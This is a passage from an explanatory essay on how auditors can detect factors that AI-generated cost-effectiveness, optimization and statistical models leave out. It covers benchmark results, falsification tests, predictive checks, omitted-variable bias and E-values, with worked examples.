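Language models did much better at finding additions than omissions. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems at the same rate, three models scored about 99.5% at finding them. On the code changes they scored at least 86.2%. The length of the text and the number of changes therefore don't fully explain why omissions are hard to find.

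The systems also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, especially with poems and numbers. Fu and colleagues suspect that a long gap is easier because the system can keep reproducing the original until it reaches a line that wasn't removed. This matters for auditors because a model that lacks a single factor would be more like the harder case.

The researchers attribute the overall weakness to attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs pieces of text when producing the next word. Attention can't give weight to a deleted line because no text is left in its place. To test this explanation, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score without reasoning rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and its score on code changes rose from 35.7% to 64.9%. Two weaker systems also improved a lot.

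This fits the explanation, but I don't think it settles the matter. A marker also shows the reader where to look and how many gaps there are, which would help a person too, however that person detects gaps. Claude still scored only 64.9% on code with every gap marked, so something besides unmarked gaps must have caused part of the difficulty. Whatever the explanation, a visible blank is easier to notice than a clean deletion, and AI-generated models rarely have blanks where the missing factors should be.

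How far the result applies to quantitative models depends on the kind of omission. For a dropped requirement, the brief serves as the original text. The comparison is harder than in AbsenceBench, though, because the reader has to recognize that "exactly two depots" in English and an equation in the code express the same requirement. Fu and colleagues tested only literal deletions, and they say a system that solved their test could still fail on subtler omissions.

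To find an absent factor, the reader has to think of it, as the business students had to think of their objectives. This is generally harder than spotting a deletion, but it is also a different skill. A language model that can't list the missing lines of a poem may still be able to point out, from its training text, that many families given chlorine don't use it. A low score on AbsenceBench is therefore a reason to distrust an AI reviewer's comparison of a quantitative model with its brief, but much weaker evidence that the reviewer can't suggest factors the brief never mentioned.

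## Can tests run on the model itself expose an omission?

A program can change a model's inputs and check whether the result responds as expected. This requires no outside data or known correct answer. Such tests reliably find some kinds of omission but cannot find others.

### Tracing inputs and setting them to extremes

Dependency tracing starts at one input and follows every formula that refers to it, then every formula that refers to those, until it reaches the result or runs out of formulas. An input with no path to the result is an unused quantity. In the semaglutide model, a trace from the 12% discontinuation rate would have ended on the input sheet.

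A path from an input to the result shows only that the input can affect the result. The model may still apply the rate to the wrong patients. A missing path doesn't always mean the factor was omitted, because the builder may have typed 12% directly into a formula instead of referring to the cell.

An extreme-value test sets an input to zero or to a very large value and checks that the output responds as it must. The chlorination model passes every such test that comes to mind:

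- If chlorine is free, the cost per death averted is $0.
- If the price doubles, so does the cost per death averted.
- If no children die, the programme averts no deaths.
- If chlorine has no effect, the programme averts no deaths.

A model that included *u*, the share of households that use the chlorine, would pass the same tests, because deaths averted are still zero when the death rate or the effect is zero. Leaving *u* out is equivalent to setting it to 1, and no test based on expectations about the other inputs can show that its true value is 0.5.

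Health economists have long lists of these tests. Büyükkaramikli, Rutten-van Mölken and colleagues (2019), in *TECH-VER*, call them black-box tests because the tester needs to see only the model's inputs and outputs. They recommend running these first, then reading the formulas cell by cell where a calculation is crucial or a result is surprising, and rebuilding the model only if the surprise remains. To improve their list, they ran it on several models, then read each model in full and added or revised a test whenever they found an error the tests had missed. *Technical validation of health economic models* (2025) expands the existing checklists to 130 tests, each with a defined expected outcome.

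Most of these tests are for verification, which means checking that the program does what its designer intended, rather than validation, which means checking that the intended model represents the world well enough. Büyükkaramikli and colleagues start by assuming a "conceptually valid" model, and say it would be a waste of time to verify a model that estimates life expectancy by rolling a die. An omitted factor is usually a flaw in the intended model, so the program can implement that model perfectly and still lack the factor.

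A long list of passed tests can obscure this difference. *Cost-effectiveness of an integrated lifestyle intervention for obesity in southern Italy* (2026) ran 84 automated tests on its calculations, some with extreme inputs, but only its own authors reviewed the structure. The tests are good evidence about the programming, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the model has the right health states.

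### NICE's automated checklist

AI systems can carry out such a checklist. NICE and Value Analytics Labs tried this on a spreadsheet model that NICE had built to compare two ways of managing asthma. For each item on NICE's own checklist, a program changed the relevant inputs and recorded the new results. OpenAI's o4-mini then compared these with the original results and decided whether the spreadsheet model had passed.

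The AI system and the human economist who had checked the model agreed on 12 of the 14 items. Item 5 sets all the quality weights for health states to zero, after which the model should produce no QALYs. The AI system correctly failed the model on this item, because the person setting up the test had left the weights that depend on age and sex at their usual values. The model passed once someone corrected this. Nobody ran item 13, which concerns side effects, because the treatment had none. *Can Generative AI Automate Health Economic Model Verification?* (Chhatwal, Samur and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trial as 12 passes in 13 tests, presumably leaving out item 13.

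The 12 agreements are weak evidence that the AI system can detect problems. The model had already passed NICE's quality checks, and all 12 agreements were passes, so a system that always answered "pass" would also have agreed on all 12. Only item 5 shows the AI system noticing a problem, which came from a single accident in the set-up.

If an AI-generated model omits side effects, a tester might skip item 13 because the model contains none. An auditor should therefore ask for a reason whenever a tester marks a checklist item as not applicable.

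### A model that passed every test

The semaglutide model passed far more tests than NICE's did. Chhatwal and colleagues used ValueGen.AI, the Value Analytics Labs tool, to validate it, which took 65 minutes and 3.7 million tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes). The model passed all 25 checks built into the spreadsheet. It also passed 11 extreme-value tests, which included changing the discount rate to 0% and 5%, setting all costs and quality weights to zero, making the treatments equally effective, and eliminating deaths.

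A separate review of the model's concept then found four structural faults. The model did not use the discontinuation rate, and it had no state for liver transplantation. It kept background mortality at 1.5% a year regardless of age. It also applied the drug's cost to every living patient, although only those with stage F2 or F3 fibrosis (scarring of the liver) should have incurred it.

Better-chosen tests could have caught all of these except the missing transplant state. Raising the discontinuation rate from 12% to 100% would have shown that it had no effect on the result, but none of the tests that the team describes varied it. If the patients' starting age was an input, raising it by 30 years would have exposed the constant mortality. A short calculation would also have exposed it. At 1.5% a year, about 55% of patients (0.985⁴⁰) survive 40 years of background risk, so more than half of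 a group aged 50 would reach 90. Moving every patient out of stages F2 and F3 would have exposed the drug-cost fault, because the drug bill would not have fallen to zero, but only an auditor who knows which patients should get the drug would think to run that test.

The missing transplant state is different, because it has no input to change. The model contains no transplant rate, no cost of surgery and no quality weight for life afterwards. Checks on the flow of patients don't reveal the omission either, because the shares of patients in the seven states still add up to 100% every year. Anyone who would have had a transplant stays in one of the other states or dies. In effect, the model describes a world without liver transplants, and it responds to changes in its inputs just as a sound model of that world would. An auditor who tried to set the transplant rate to 100% would discover that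 there isn't one, but would have to think of transplants first.

The model's estimate of $10,228 per QALY also differed widely from the $42,200 to $44,138 in an earlier published analysis. Chhatwal and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to different drug prices. Even if they are right, a price difference that changes the result fourfold could easily hide the effects of the structural faults.

### Looking for constraints that have no effect

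In optimization, an auditor can test for a missing constraint by making it impossible to ignore. The threshold tester in ReLoop, the system built by Lian and colleagues, works this way. A language model lists the constraints and cost terms that the brief calls for. A program then changes the number behind each one drastically, for example by multiplying a capacity by 0.001 or a demand by 100, and solves the model again. If *z* is the original optimal value and *z′* the new one, the tester calculates

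*r* = |*z′* − *z*| / |*z*|

If *r* is below 5%, the tester reports the constraint or cost term as probably missing. If *r* is between 5% and 30%, the tester records the result as uncertain. If *r* is above 30%, or no plan is feasible, the tester treats the result as evidence that the constraint or term is present.

These tests and the repairs they prompted raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 75.4% to 79.8% on a benchmark of fairly short problems. They didn't change its strict accuracy on the harder retail problems. Lian and colleagues explain that most of the faulty retail models broke the problem down incorrectly but still responded plausibly to the changes. They also list "unrepresented problem structures" among the errors that the method doesn't cover.

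The tester's other weakness is that it can mistake a constraint that has no effect for a missing one. Li and Hai, in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, give the example of a bakery chain choosing which of three depots to operate. The cheapest plan costs $2,760 a week and leaves the depot in Aston closed. Cutting Aston's capacity to almost zero therefore changes nothing, and the tester reports a missing constraint in a correct model. A lower threshold would not help, because the response is exactly zero, as it would be if the constraint were missing. Li and Hai prove that any threshold above zero produces false alarms on some correct models, while a threshold of zero never flags anything.

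Zhang and colleagues also ran ReLoop's tests on their 18,204 outputs from Qwen2.5 models, but the tests reached a verdict on only 803. In 375 of those 803, the mathematics and code provably differed, and the tests flagged 324 of them (86%). The tests also flagged 369 outputs whose mathematics and code provably matched. At most 428 matching outputs (803 minus 375) can have had a verdict, so the tests flagged at least 86% of these too. Some of the flags on matching outputs may have been justified, because the mathematics and code can both lack the same requirement. Even so, a flag gave almost no indication of whether the mathematics and code agreed.

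### The falsification battery

Li and Hai replace the threshold with a set of responses that every correct model must show, and call the resulting collection of tests a falsification battery. It works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the brief and makes a table of its numbers. Each row gives a number's value, its type, and the product or activity it belongs to. The types are capacity, requirement, rate (such as hours per unit), cost, reward and ratio. The language model also records whether the brief asks for a minimum or a maximum.
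2. A language model writes the optimization model, referring to the brief's numbers only by their rows in the table. A program rejects the model if it leaves out a quantity in the table (ratios are exempt).
3. A program changes the numbers, solves the model again, and compares each response with what the number's type requires.

Suppose a bakery must supply at least 80 loaves a day. A white loaf costs $1 to bake and a rye loaf $2, and the oven can bake at most 120 loaves a day. The table contains one requirement (80), one capacity (120) and two costs ($1 and $2). With *w* white loaves and *r* rye loaves, the correct model is:

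- minimize *w* + 2*r*
- subject to *w* + *r* ≥ 80, *w* + *r* ≤ 120, and *w*, *r* ≥ 0

The answer is 80 white loaves for $80. An AI system that leaves out *w* + *r* ≤ 120 gets the same answer, as in the warehouse example.

To see how the incomplete model does on the battery of tests, we set aside the check in step 2 and write *v(b)* for the lowest cost when the oven's limit is *b*.

The direction test raises the limit from 120 to 240. A higher limit permits new plans and rules out none, so the minimum cost *v* can't rise. It stays at $80 in both the correct and the incomplete model. Both pass, because the test detects a constraint written backwards but not one that has no effect.

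The curvature test compares three equally spaced limits. When fractions of a loaf are allowed, *v* must be convex, which means that

*v*((*b*₁ + *b*₂)/2) ≤ (*v*(*b*₁) + *v*(*b*₂))/2

In economic terms, each extra unit of capacity saves at most as much as the one before. Problems restricted to whole numbers can break this rule, so the battery tests a version that allows fractions. The incomplete model passes again, because a constant cost satisfies the inequality.

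The limit test sets the oven's capacity to zero. A correct model then has no feasible plan, because the oven can't bake the 80 loaves. The incomplete model still returns 80 loaves for $80, so it fails the test.

Other tests in the battery use extreme values. Pricing white loaves at $1 million each must give the same result as banning them, which is 80 rye loaves for $160. If the model omitted the cost of white loaves, its plan would still include them at no cost. Reducing all requirements to zero must bring the cost to zero, if every cost comes from an activity. An exchange test swaps all the numbers for two products that play identical roles, which must leave the optimal value unchanged.

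Every correct model passes the test, so a failure proves a fault. The tester doesn't have to choose a threshold or judge how large a response should be. A pass is much weaker evidence, because an incorrect model may also respond correctly at the settings tested.

But the proof assumes that the table is correct, so a sound model can fail if the language model labels a unit cost as a requirement. This happened often when the small model Qwen2.5-7B wrote the tables. The battery flagged 155 of 562 generated models whose answers were correct. Li and Hai's review found that 119 of the 155 were faithful to the brief and had failed because of errors in the table. Another 31 had structural faults other than the ones the tests had identified, and in the remaining five the tests had identified a real fault. Skipping tests where the model's use of a number contradicts its label cut the 155 flags to 13,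 but also reduced the share of wrong models caught from 27.6% to 15.9%.

### What the battery found

For their main experiment, Li and Hai took 326 correct models with human-written formulations, mostly of short textbook-style problems, and made 6,947 altered versions with one change each. This table shows what share of several kinds the battery and the threshold tester flagged:

| Change to the model | Battery, with the human formulation | Battery, without it | Threshold tester |
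|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |
| Constraint left out | 42.9% | 0.0% | 86.8% |
| Cost or reward left out | 44.2% | 19.9% | 89.8% |
| Constraint reversed | 73.3% | 49.6% | 63.6% |
| Minimum and maximum confused | 100.0% | 100.0% | 56.4% |
| Redundant constraint added | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |

With the human formulation, the battery found 56.1% of the core errors, which are mixed-up limits and the four faults in the middle rows. For some kinds of fault, the proofs guarantee or at least predict detection only under stated conditions, such as the problem having no feasible plan at zero capacity. The battery found 70.0% of these faults when it could certify the conditions and 23.5% when it could not.

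The threshold tester found about twice as many missing constraints, but it also flagged more than half of the correct models. Whether the extra detections justify the false alarms depends on how much harm the false alarms do, since a needless repair can damage a correct model.

The battery also caught 40.4% of the 1,321 faults that left the optimal value unchanged. Missing constraints are often faults of this kind. Zhang and colleagues deleted constraints from optimization models, and in the cases where they could prove that this changed the set of permitted plans, the optimal value stayed the same 53.5% of the time.

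The 0.0% for missing constraints without the human formulation is the most important figure in the table. The limit test on the bakery's oven depends on knowing that zero capacity makes the problem impossible. A human reader sees this at once, but the battery has to solve the human-written formulation with the capacity set to zero. Where it could do this, it caught all 270 missing constraints. Without that formulation, it has only the AI-generated model, and a model with no oven limit gives no reason to expect that an oven limit matters.

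Someone who already has a complete human formulation rarely needs an AI system to write another, so in ordinary use the simple check in step 2 has to find most dropped constraints. The table has a row for the oven's limit of 120 loaves, and because the incomplete model never refers to that row, the program rejects the model without solving it. This check is also a form of dependency tracing, but it starts from the items in the brief instead of the model's own input sheet.

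A requirement that has no number of its own can escape this check. In the depot problem, a depot can ship only if the chain operates it. Li and Hai deleted this rule for the depot in Brook, and the battery detected no problem, even though the lowest cost fell from $2,760 to $2,150. The $610 difference equals Brook's weekly operating cost, as expected if the plan used Brook for shipping without including that cost.

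### Proved blind spots

Li and Hai also prove that the battery of tests will not detect certain errors. One of these, multiplying the whole objective by a positive number, is harmless because it changes the reported cost but not the best plan.

The problem is more serious when a constraint never binds at any setting tested. If the bakery also has only enough flour for 10,000 loaves, and no test pushes production near that limit or changes it, the model behaves the same with and without the flour constraint. The formal proof concerns adding such a constraint to a correct model, but the same reasoning applies to leaving one out. More tests can reduce the problem, but any fixed set of tests will leave some settings unexamined.

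The third case is a number that is wrong by a constant factor, such as minutes entered as hours. All the responses keep the right direction and shape, so normally only an exchange test can detect the error, and only if the number belongs to one of two products with identical roles. When Li and Hai multiplied single numbers by 10, the test battery caught 38.8% of the errors, nearly all through exchange tests.

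The experiments matched these predictions, including the zeros for rescaled objectives and redundant constraints. When the battery finds no faults, the result is therefore easier to interpret than the same result from the threshold tester, because an auditor knows in advance which faults the battery cannot detect.

### Departures from the brief and gaps in it

Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which the AI system omitted requirements from both the mathematics and the code. The task was to find the cheapest combination of four tour packages that met two capacity limits and two minimum levels of quality. The mathematics included one of the capacity limits and the code included both, but neither included the quality requirements. The cheapest plan was therefore to offer no tours, at a cost of zero. Making the mathematics match the code left the answer at zero. Adding the two quality requirements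 raised it to 16,300, the correct answer.

A check for unused numbers would have caught this, because neither version used the minimum quality levels. Where possible, Zhang and colleagues use a more thorough method. They translate the brief's requirements into logical conditions, then have a solver search for a plan that satisfies the model but violates the brief. For the bakery, 130 loaves would be such a plan. The method depends on translating the requirements correctly, and it is often inconclusive. In an audit of 654 outputs, 293 met every translated requirement, 54 violated an explicit one, 232 remained undecided, and the rest had a different kind of discrepancy.

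All these methods check the model against its brief. The chlorination model uses every quantity in its brief correctly, so a table of those quantities would have no unused row, and the model would respond in the right direction to a change in any of them. Household use is missing from the brief, so its absence from the model creates no mismatch for these methods to detect.

A stronger language model would probably mislabel fewer numbers and produce fewer false alarms, but even a perfect table of the brief's contents would not include a factor missing from the brief.

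### Using the tests on cost-effectiveness models

Li and Hai's proofs concern models that search for the best plan. A typical cost-effectiveness model only calculates what happens under each treatment, so the proofs don't apply to it directly. Several of the tests still work if the auditor adapts them.

The table of quantities and the check for unused rows need little change. The types of quantity would be costs, probabilities, quality weights, effect sizes and discount rates. A row for the 12% discontinuation rate would have exposed the gap in the semaglutide model without any test runs.

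Direction tests need more care, because a better treatment can have a higher cost per QALY. Suppose a new drug costs $40,000 more than the old one and adds 1 QALY. If it also kept patients alive for another year, at a quality weight of 0.5 and with $30,000 of extra care, it would cost $70,000 more for 1.5 QALYs, or about $46,700 per QALY. A test that required the ratio to fall when survival improved would flag a correct model. Testing total costs and total QALYs separately is safer.

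A stricter test can replace the curvature test for prices. If a drug's price doesn't affect which patients receive it or what happens to them, total cost is the sum of each price multiplied by its quantity. Raising the drug's price from $0 to $1,000 must therefore add as much to total cost as raising it from $1,000 to $2,000. Unequal increases suggest a rebate, a cap or a mistake.

Tests of limiting cases are the easiest to adapt, and health economists already use them. Setting all quality weights to zero must give zero QALYs, and two treatments with identical inputs should give identical results unless there is a stated reason for them to differ.

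A close counterpart to the exchange test is to swap all the inputs of the new treatment with those of the old one, after which the differences in cost and QALYs should change sign. NICE notes that modellers commonly make such swaps, although its trial left them out. A swap can expose some omissions that the simpler tests miss. For example, if the model has formulas for the cost of monitoring one treatment but not the other, the swapped results won't mirror the originals. The swap won't reveal the omission if the model leaves out monitoring for both treatments.

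An auditor can also add rows to the table for factors that the brief doesn't mention. With a row for household use, the check for unused quantities would reveal the gap in the chlorination model. That row has to come from outside the brief and the model, either from knowledge of similar programmes or from data on what happened when people received chlorine.

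## Can data reveal a missing variable?

Data can reveal a missing variable when they include the outcome the model predicts. In most cases, they must also include the variable itself or something closely related to it.

### Errors that line up with another variable

A residual is the recorded value minus the value the model predicts. If a model includes everything that matters, its residuals should look like random noise whatever an auditor plots them against.

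Suppose six villages have had chlorine dispensers for a year, and a model predicts one case of severe diarrhoea for every ten children. (These figures are invented too.)

| Village | Children | Predicted cases | Recorded cases | Residual | Walk to the dispenser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 20 | 14 | −6 | 5 minutes |
| B | 400 | 40 | 35 | −5 | 10 minutes |
| C | 300 | 30 | 26 | −4 | 15 minutes |
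| D | 300 | 30 | 34 | +4 | 30 minutes |
| E | 400 | 40 | 45 | +5 | 35 minutes |
| F | 200 | 20 | 26 | +6 | 40 minutes |

The predicted and recorded totals are both 180, and the residuals show no pattern against the number of children, the model's only input. But when the villages are ordered by walking time, the residuals rise from each village to the next. Families who live far from a dispenser presumably use less chlorine, and the model has no term for that. An auditor without the walking times in the last column would see nothing unusual in the six errors.

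The pattern shows only that the model lacks something related to distance. The cause could be that remote villages have dirtier water or are further from a clinic.

A posterior predictive check turns this kind of comparison into a test. The analyst first fits the model to the data, which gives a probability distribution for its unknown numbers, and then follows three steps:

1. Draw values from that distribution, use them to simulate a dataset as large as the real one, and repeat this thousands of times.
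2. Choose a test statistic, which is a single number calculated from a dataset, such as its average or its largest value.
3. Find the share of simulated datasets whose statistic is at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value, and a value close to 0 or 1 means that the model can't reproduce that feature of the data.

The result depends heavily on the choice of statistic. If cases occur independently, a village that expects 30 cases will usually get between about 25 and 35. Errors of 4 to 6 cases are therefore ordinary, and a statistic based on the total or on the typical size of the errors would not reveal a problem. A better statistic is the number of cases in the three far villages minus the number in the three near ones. In the real data, this difference is 105 − 75 = 30, and the simulations would produce one at least that large only about 1.4% of the time.

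### Checks proposed by a language model

Choosing a good statistic takes knowledge of the subject, so it was hard to automate before language models. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 Turbo to write statistics based on a description of the dataset, the column names and the code of the statistical model, without giving it the data. In the main tests, it wrote 24 statistics for each statistical model, as short Python functions. A program then calculates the p-values from simulated data, and the language model explains the significant results in plain English.

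To filter out plausible criticisms that the data don't support, the statistical test has to account for the number of checks. With 24 independent checks and a 5% threshold, a sound model would fail at least one check 71% of the time. CriticAL therefore applies a Bonferroni correction, which in effect multiplies each p-value by the number of checks. When Li and colleagues tested it on data generated by the model under review, the false alarm rate stayed close to the chosen threshold. CriticAL also found more real discrepancies than a fixed pair of statistics, the mean and variance, at every false alarm rate.

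The correction makes real omissions harder to find in small datasets. If the village comparison were one of 24 checks, its p-value would rise from 1.4% to 34%, and CriticAL would discard it. If the same pattern appeared in 24 villages instead of six, the uncorrected p-value would be a few in a million, which would be well below the cutoff even after correction.

In one experiment, Li and colleagues tested for a missing variable by generating data in which a home's radon level depended on uranium in the ground and the floor where radon was measured. They added two irrelevant columns, county and soil, and gave CriticAL a model that used only uranium. Five of CriticAL's 20 criticisms were significant at the 1% level, and four of those identified floor as the missing variable. The fifth was correct that the model got the range of radon values wrong, but it didn't explain why. A language model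 without the statistical tests gave generic advice, and revisions based on that advice often added every column, including the irrelevant ones.

The dataset included the floor, which the model omitted, and CriticAL had access to the variable's name. If nobody had recorded the floor, no statistic could have compared basements with upstairs rooms. At best, two clusters of radon values might have suggested two kinds of room.

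### Later systems

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, measured how many faults such checks find in probabilistic programs. They took 20 correct programs, made a faulty version of each that still ran, and generated ten datasets for each pair. The detection rate depended on what the checker had to compare the program with:

| Method | Faults found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
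| Ordinary software tests | 0% | 0% |
| Predictive checks and diagnostics of the fitting process | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus a standard regression as a comparison | 68% | 2% |
| The same, plus a search through a small library of standard models | 78% | 2% |
| Predictive checks and diagnostics, plus the correct program | 88% | 2% |

Two of the 20 faults were missing terms. One program lacked a variable, and another lacked the square of a variable it included. Comparing how much probability the faulty and correct programs gave to unseen data exposed both faults. The predictive checks looked at features such as the mean, spread and largest value. They have little chance of finding a missing variable, because the fitted program treats that variable's effect as extra noise and so still simulates data with about the right mean and spread. An auditor won't have the correct program. A standard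 regression on every available column is a reasonable substitute, but it covers only recorded variables.

Xu and colleagues also had nine AI systems write programs from scratch. Of the programs that ran, between 15% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 47% (GPT-4o mini) were statistically wrong. Most of these had the wrong probability distribution or a similar fault, so the percentages are not omission rates. The team also sent faulty programs back for repair. The more capable systems fixed 84% of them when given the results of the statistical checks, 71% when given a review by another language model, and 46% with no feedback. When told that all the ordinary software tests had passed, they fixed 36%, fewer than with no feedback.

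Other systems search for a better model when a check fails. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) prompts a language model for new structures when the current model's typical prediction error is too large. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also runs its own experiments. In one set of experiments, 359 people judged which of two sequences of coin flips looked more random. One AI agent wrote test statistics to find where the best existing theory failed, and another proposed new theories. The winning theory allowed people to differ in how strongly a long run of heads or tails counted against randomness. The published theories the system started from lacked this factor.

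New data can include variables that the existing dataset lacks, but a person or a language model still has to propose the missing factor. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026) describes the language model's ability to propose relevant structures as the bottleneck in its system.

### Omitted variable bias

All these methods rely on finding places where a model predicts badly. But a model can predict well and still give the wrong answer to the question the user cares about.

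Suppose that a household's use of chlorine, *x*, and of soap, *z*, both prevent illness, and that the number of cases prevented is *y* = *bx* + *cz*. Households that use more chlorine also tend to use more soap, so that *z* rises by *d* for each unit of *x*. We can write *z* = *dx* + *e*, where *e* is the part of soap use that is unrelated to chlorine. Substituting this gives

*y* = *bx* + *c*(*dx* + *e*) = (*b* + *cd*)*x* + *ce*

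A regression of *y* on *x* alone therefore estimates *b* + *cd* instead of *b*. The difference, *cd*, is the omitted variable bias. With *b* = 2, *c* = 3 and *d* = 0.5, the estimate is 3.5 instead of 2. According to *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022), econometricians call the general result the omitted-variable bias formula and statisticians call it Cochran's formula.

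Households that use one more unit of chlorine do have 3.5 fewer cases on average. But a charity that hands out chlorine without soap will prevent only 2 cases per unit, so the regression overstates the benefit by 75%.

The regression fits well despite the missing variable. The residuals are 3*e*, which by definition is unrelated to *x*, so plotting them against chlorine use shows no pattern. If the standard deviation is 1 for *x* and 0.1 for *e*, the regression explains 99.3% of the variation in *y*. It will predict equally well for new households from the same population, and it will pass a posterior predictive check. It fails only when somebody changes *x* without changing *z*, as the charity plans to do. Xu and colleagues list this among the limits of their method, since two programs can make identical predictions but represent different causal relationships.

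The part of the missing variable, soap use, that moves with chlorine (*dx*) biases the estimate but does not appear in the residuals. Only the unrelated part (*e*) appears there, and it causes no bias. The missing variables that are easiest to find from errors may therefore be the less harmful ones. *The sensitivity of linear regression coefficients' confidence limits* (2009) makes the related point that a variable's link with the treatment affects the bias more than its link with the outcome does, though analysts measure the treatment link less often.

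If someone has recorded soap use, adding it to the regression brings the estimate back to about 2, unless soap use and chlorine use are almost perfectly correlated. A randomized trial also avoids the problem, because assigning chlorine by lottery makes *d* zero on average, even for variables nobody has thought of.

Many cost-effectiveness models take their effect sizes from non-randomized studies. In that case the variable is missing from the study behind the input, and an auditor who reads only the model will see just a number with a citation.

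### How strong would an unseen variable have to be?

A confounder is a variable that affects both the treatment people get and the outcome. Even if nobody has measured a confounder, an analyst can calculate how strong it would need to be to explain away a result. The E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding proposed in 2017, gives this strength for a risk ratio, which is the risk in one group divided by the risk in another.

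Suppose a confounder is linked to the treatment by a risk ratio of *u* and to the outcome by a risk ratio of *v*. It can then distort the observed risk ratio by a factor of at most *uv*/(*u* + *v* − 1). If both links have the same strength *E*, the confounder can explain the whole result only if *E*²/(2*E* − 1) is at least *RR*. Solving for the smallest such *E* gives

*E* = *RR* + √(*RR*(*RR* − 1))

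Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, work through an example with a risk ratio (*RR*) of 3.6. The E-value is 3.6 + √(3.6 × 2.6) = 6.66, so to fully explain the association, a confounder would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome by risk ratios of about 6.66. If one link were weaker, the other would have to be stronger. For a risk ratio below 1, the analyst first replaces *RR* with 1/*RR*.

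Confounders can explain away small effects much more easily. Suppose the 10% reduction in the chlorination model came from comparing families who chose to use chlorine with families who didn't. The risk ratio is 0.90, so the E-value is only 1.46. Handwashing or family income could plausibly have links that strong. By the same formula, links of 1.16 would be enough to change the decision, because the programme exceeds the funder's $20,000 limit once the true reduction falls below 8.3%.

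Cinelli and Hazlett's robustness value does the same job for regressions. Here the strength of a confounder is the share of the remaining variation that it explains, after the variables in the regression have explained what they can. If the treatment's coefficient has a t-statistic of *t* with *n* degrees of freedom, and *f*² = *t*²/*n*, then

*RV* = ½(√(*f*⁴ + 4*f*²) − *f*²)

With *t* = 4 and *n* = 100, *f*² is 0.16 and *RV* is 0.33. A confounder that explained 33% of the remaining variation in both the treatment and the outcome would reduce the estimated effect to zero. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes a companion statistic for the worst case, in which the confounder explains all the remaining variation in the outcome. In this example, such a confounder would need to explain only 14% of the remaining variation in the treatment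 to reduce the estimate to zero.

These numbers show how strong a missing variable must be, not whether one exists. An analyst can judge whether that strength is realistic by treating a measured variable as missing and seeing how strong it would have been. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) uses such benchmarks to assess whether a trial's result would hold in a different population. The benchmarks help, but the unmeasured variable may be stronger than the measured ones. A review of open problems, *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), calls judging plausibility one of the most challenging parts of a sensitivity analysis.

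Language models can already calculate E-values. Xiang and colleagues gave four models the details of four published studies, which reported 11 E-values in total. ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro calculated all 11 correctly without having the formula in the prompt, while DeepSeek V3 was off by up to 0.23. All four also suggested unmeasured confounders that the team considered plausible, but the experiment could not show whether any of these variables had actually biased the studies.

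Some researchers have tried to use data to test for missing confounders. In *Mitigating Hidden Confounding by Progressive Confounder Imputation via Large Language Models* (2025), a language model proposes a confounder and guesses its value for each person. A statistical test then checks whether the treatment is independent of the potential outcomes once the analysis accounts for the new variable. Each person has only one observed outcome, so the language model also guesses what would have happened under the other treatment. *VIGOR+* (2025) extends this way of generating confounders by feeding results back to the language model. Testing guessed confounders against guessed outcomes may show that the language model's guesses are consistent with each other, but it can't provide evidence about a variable that nobody measured.

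### Naming the variable missing from a causal diagram

A causal diagram shows variables as points, with an arrow from each cause to its effects. If a researcher deletes one variable from an accepted diagram, the question of what is missing has a known answer. *Context-Aware Reasoning On Parametric Knowledge for Inferring Causal Variables* (Sheth, Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2025) builds a benchmark this way from published diagrams.

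In the easiest version, the language model picked the missing variable from a list in which the other options were absurd, such as book sales in a diagram about lung disease. GPT-4 was right every time on most of the diagrams. In a version closer to an audit, the language model had no list and made five suggestions for each missing variable. A second language model then rated the best of the five for its match with the real answer. This table shows the average ratings, rescaled so that 1 is a perfect match, and how many of the diagram's variable names the two systems could recite from memory:

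| Diagram | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Names recited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.90 | 0.89 | All |
| Survey (choice of transport) | 0.67 | 0.71 | All |
| Asia (shortness of breath) | 0.76 | 0.78 | All |
| Child (lung illness) | 0.53 | 0.60 | All |
| Car insurance | 0.56 | 0.58 | All |
| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 0.75 | 0.76 | All |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.98 | 0.91 | About half |
| Law | 0.78 | 0.80 | None |

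These are good scores for systems that are now old, but the test was lenient in two ways. The language model got credit for its best suggestion and no penalty for the other four, so the ratings resemble recall and don't measure precision. The model also saw every arrow to and from the gap, whereas real omissions rarely leave a visible gap.

For confounders, GPT-4o scored 0.95 on a diagram of protein signalling by Sachs and colleagues, 0.70 on Alarm and 0.73 on car insurance. The smaller systems' scores on the Sachs diagram ranged from 0.10 to 0.95. All the systems tended to do worse on variables at the edges of a diagram (those that nothing else in the diagram causes, and final outcomes) than on those in the middle. A forgotten side effect or cost would often be at the edge.

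The answers to such tests may have been in the training data. The last column of the table shows that this is a real possibility for six of the eight diagrams. Yet GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored higher on average on the two diagrams they couldn't fully recite, which suggests that recitation doesn't explain most of the result.

Other evidence is less reassuring. In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 on old causal diagrams and on four published after its training data ended. Given only a diagram's name, it listed the variables of Cancer and Alarm perfectly but scored zero on all four new diagrams. A method that has a language model draw the arrows got an F1 score of 0.93 on the older Asia diagram and 0.54 on a new Alzheimer's diagram of similar size.

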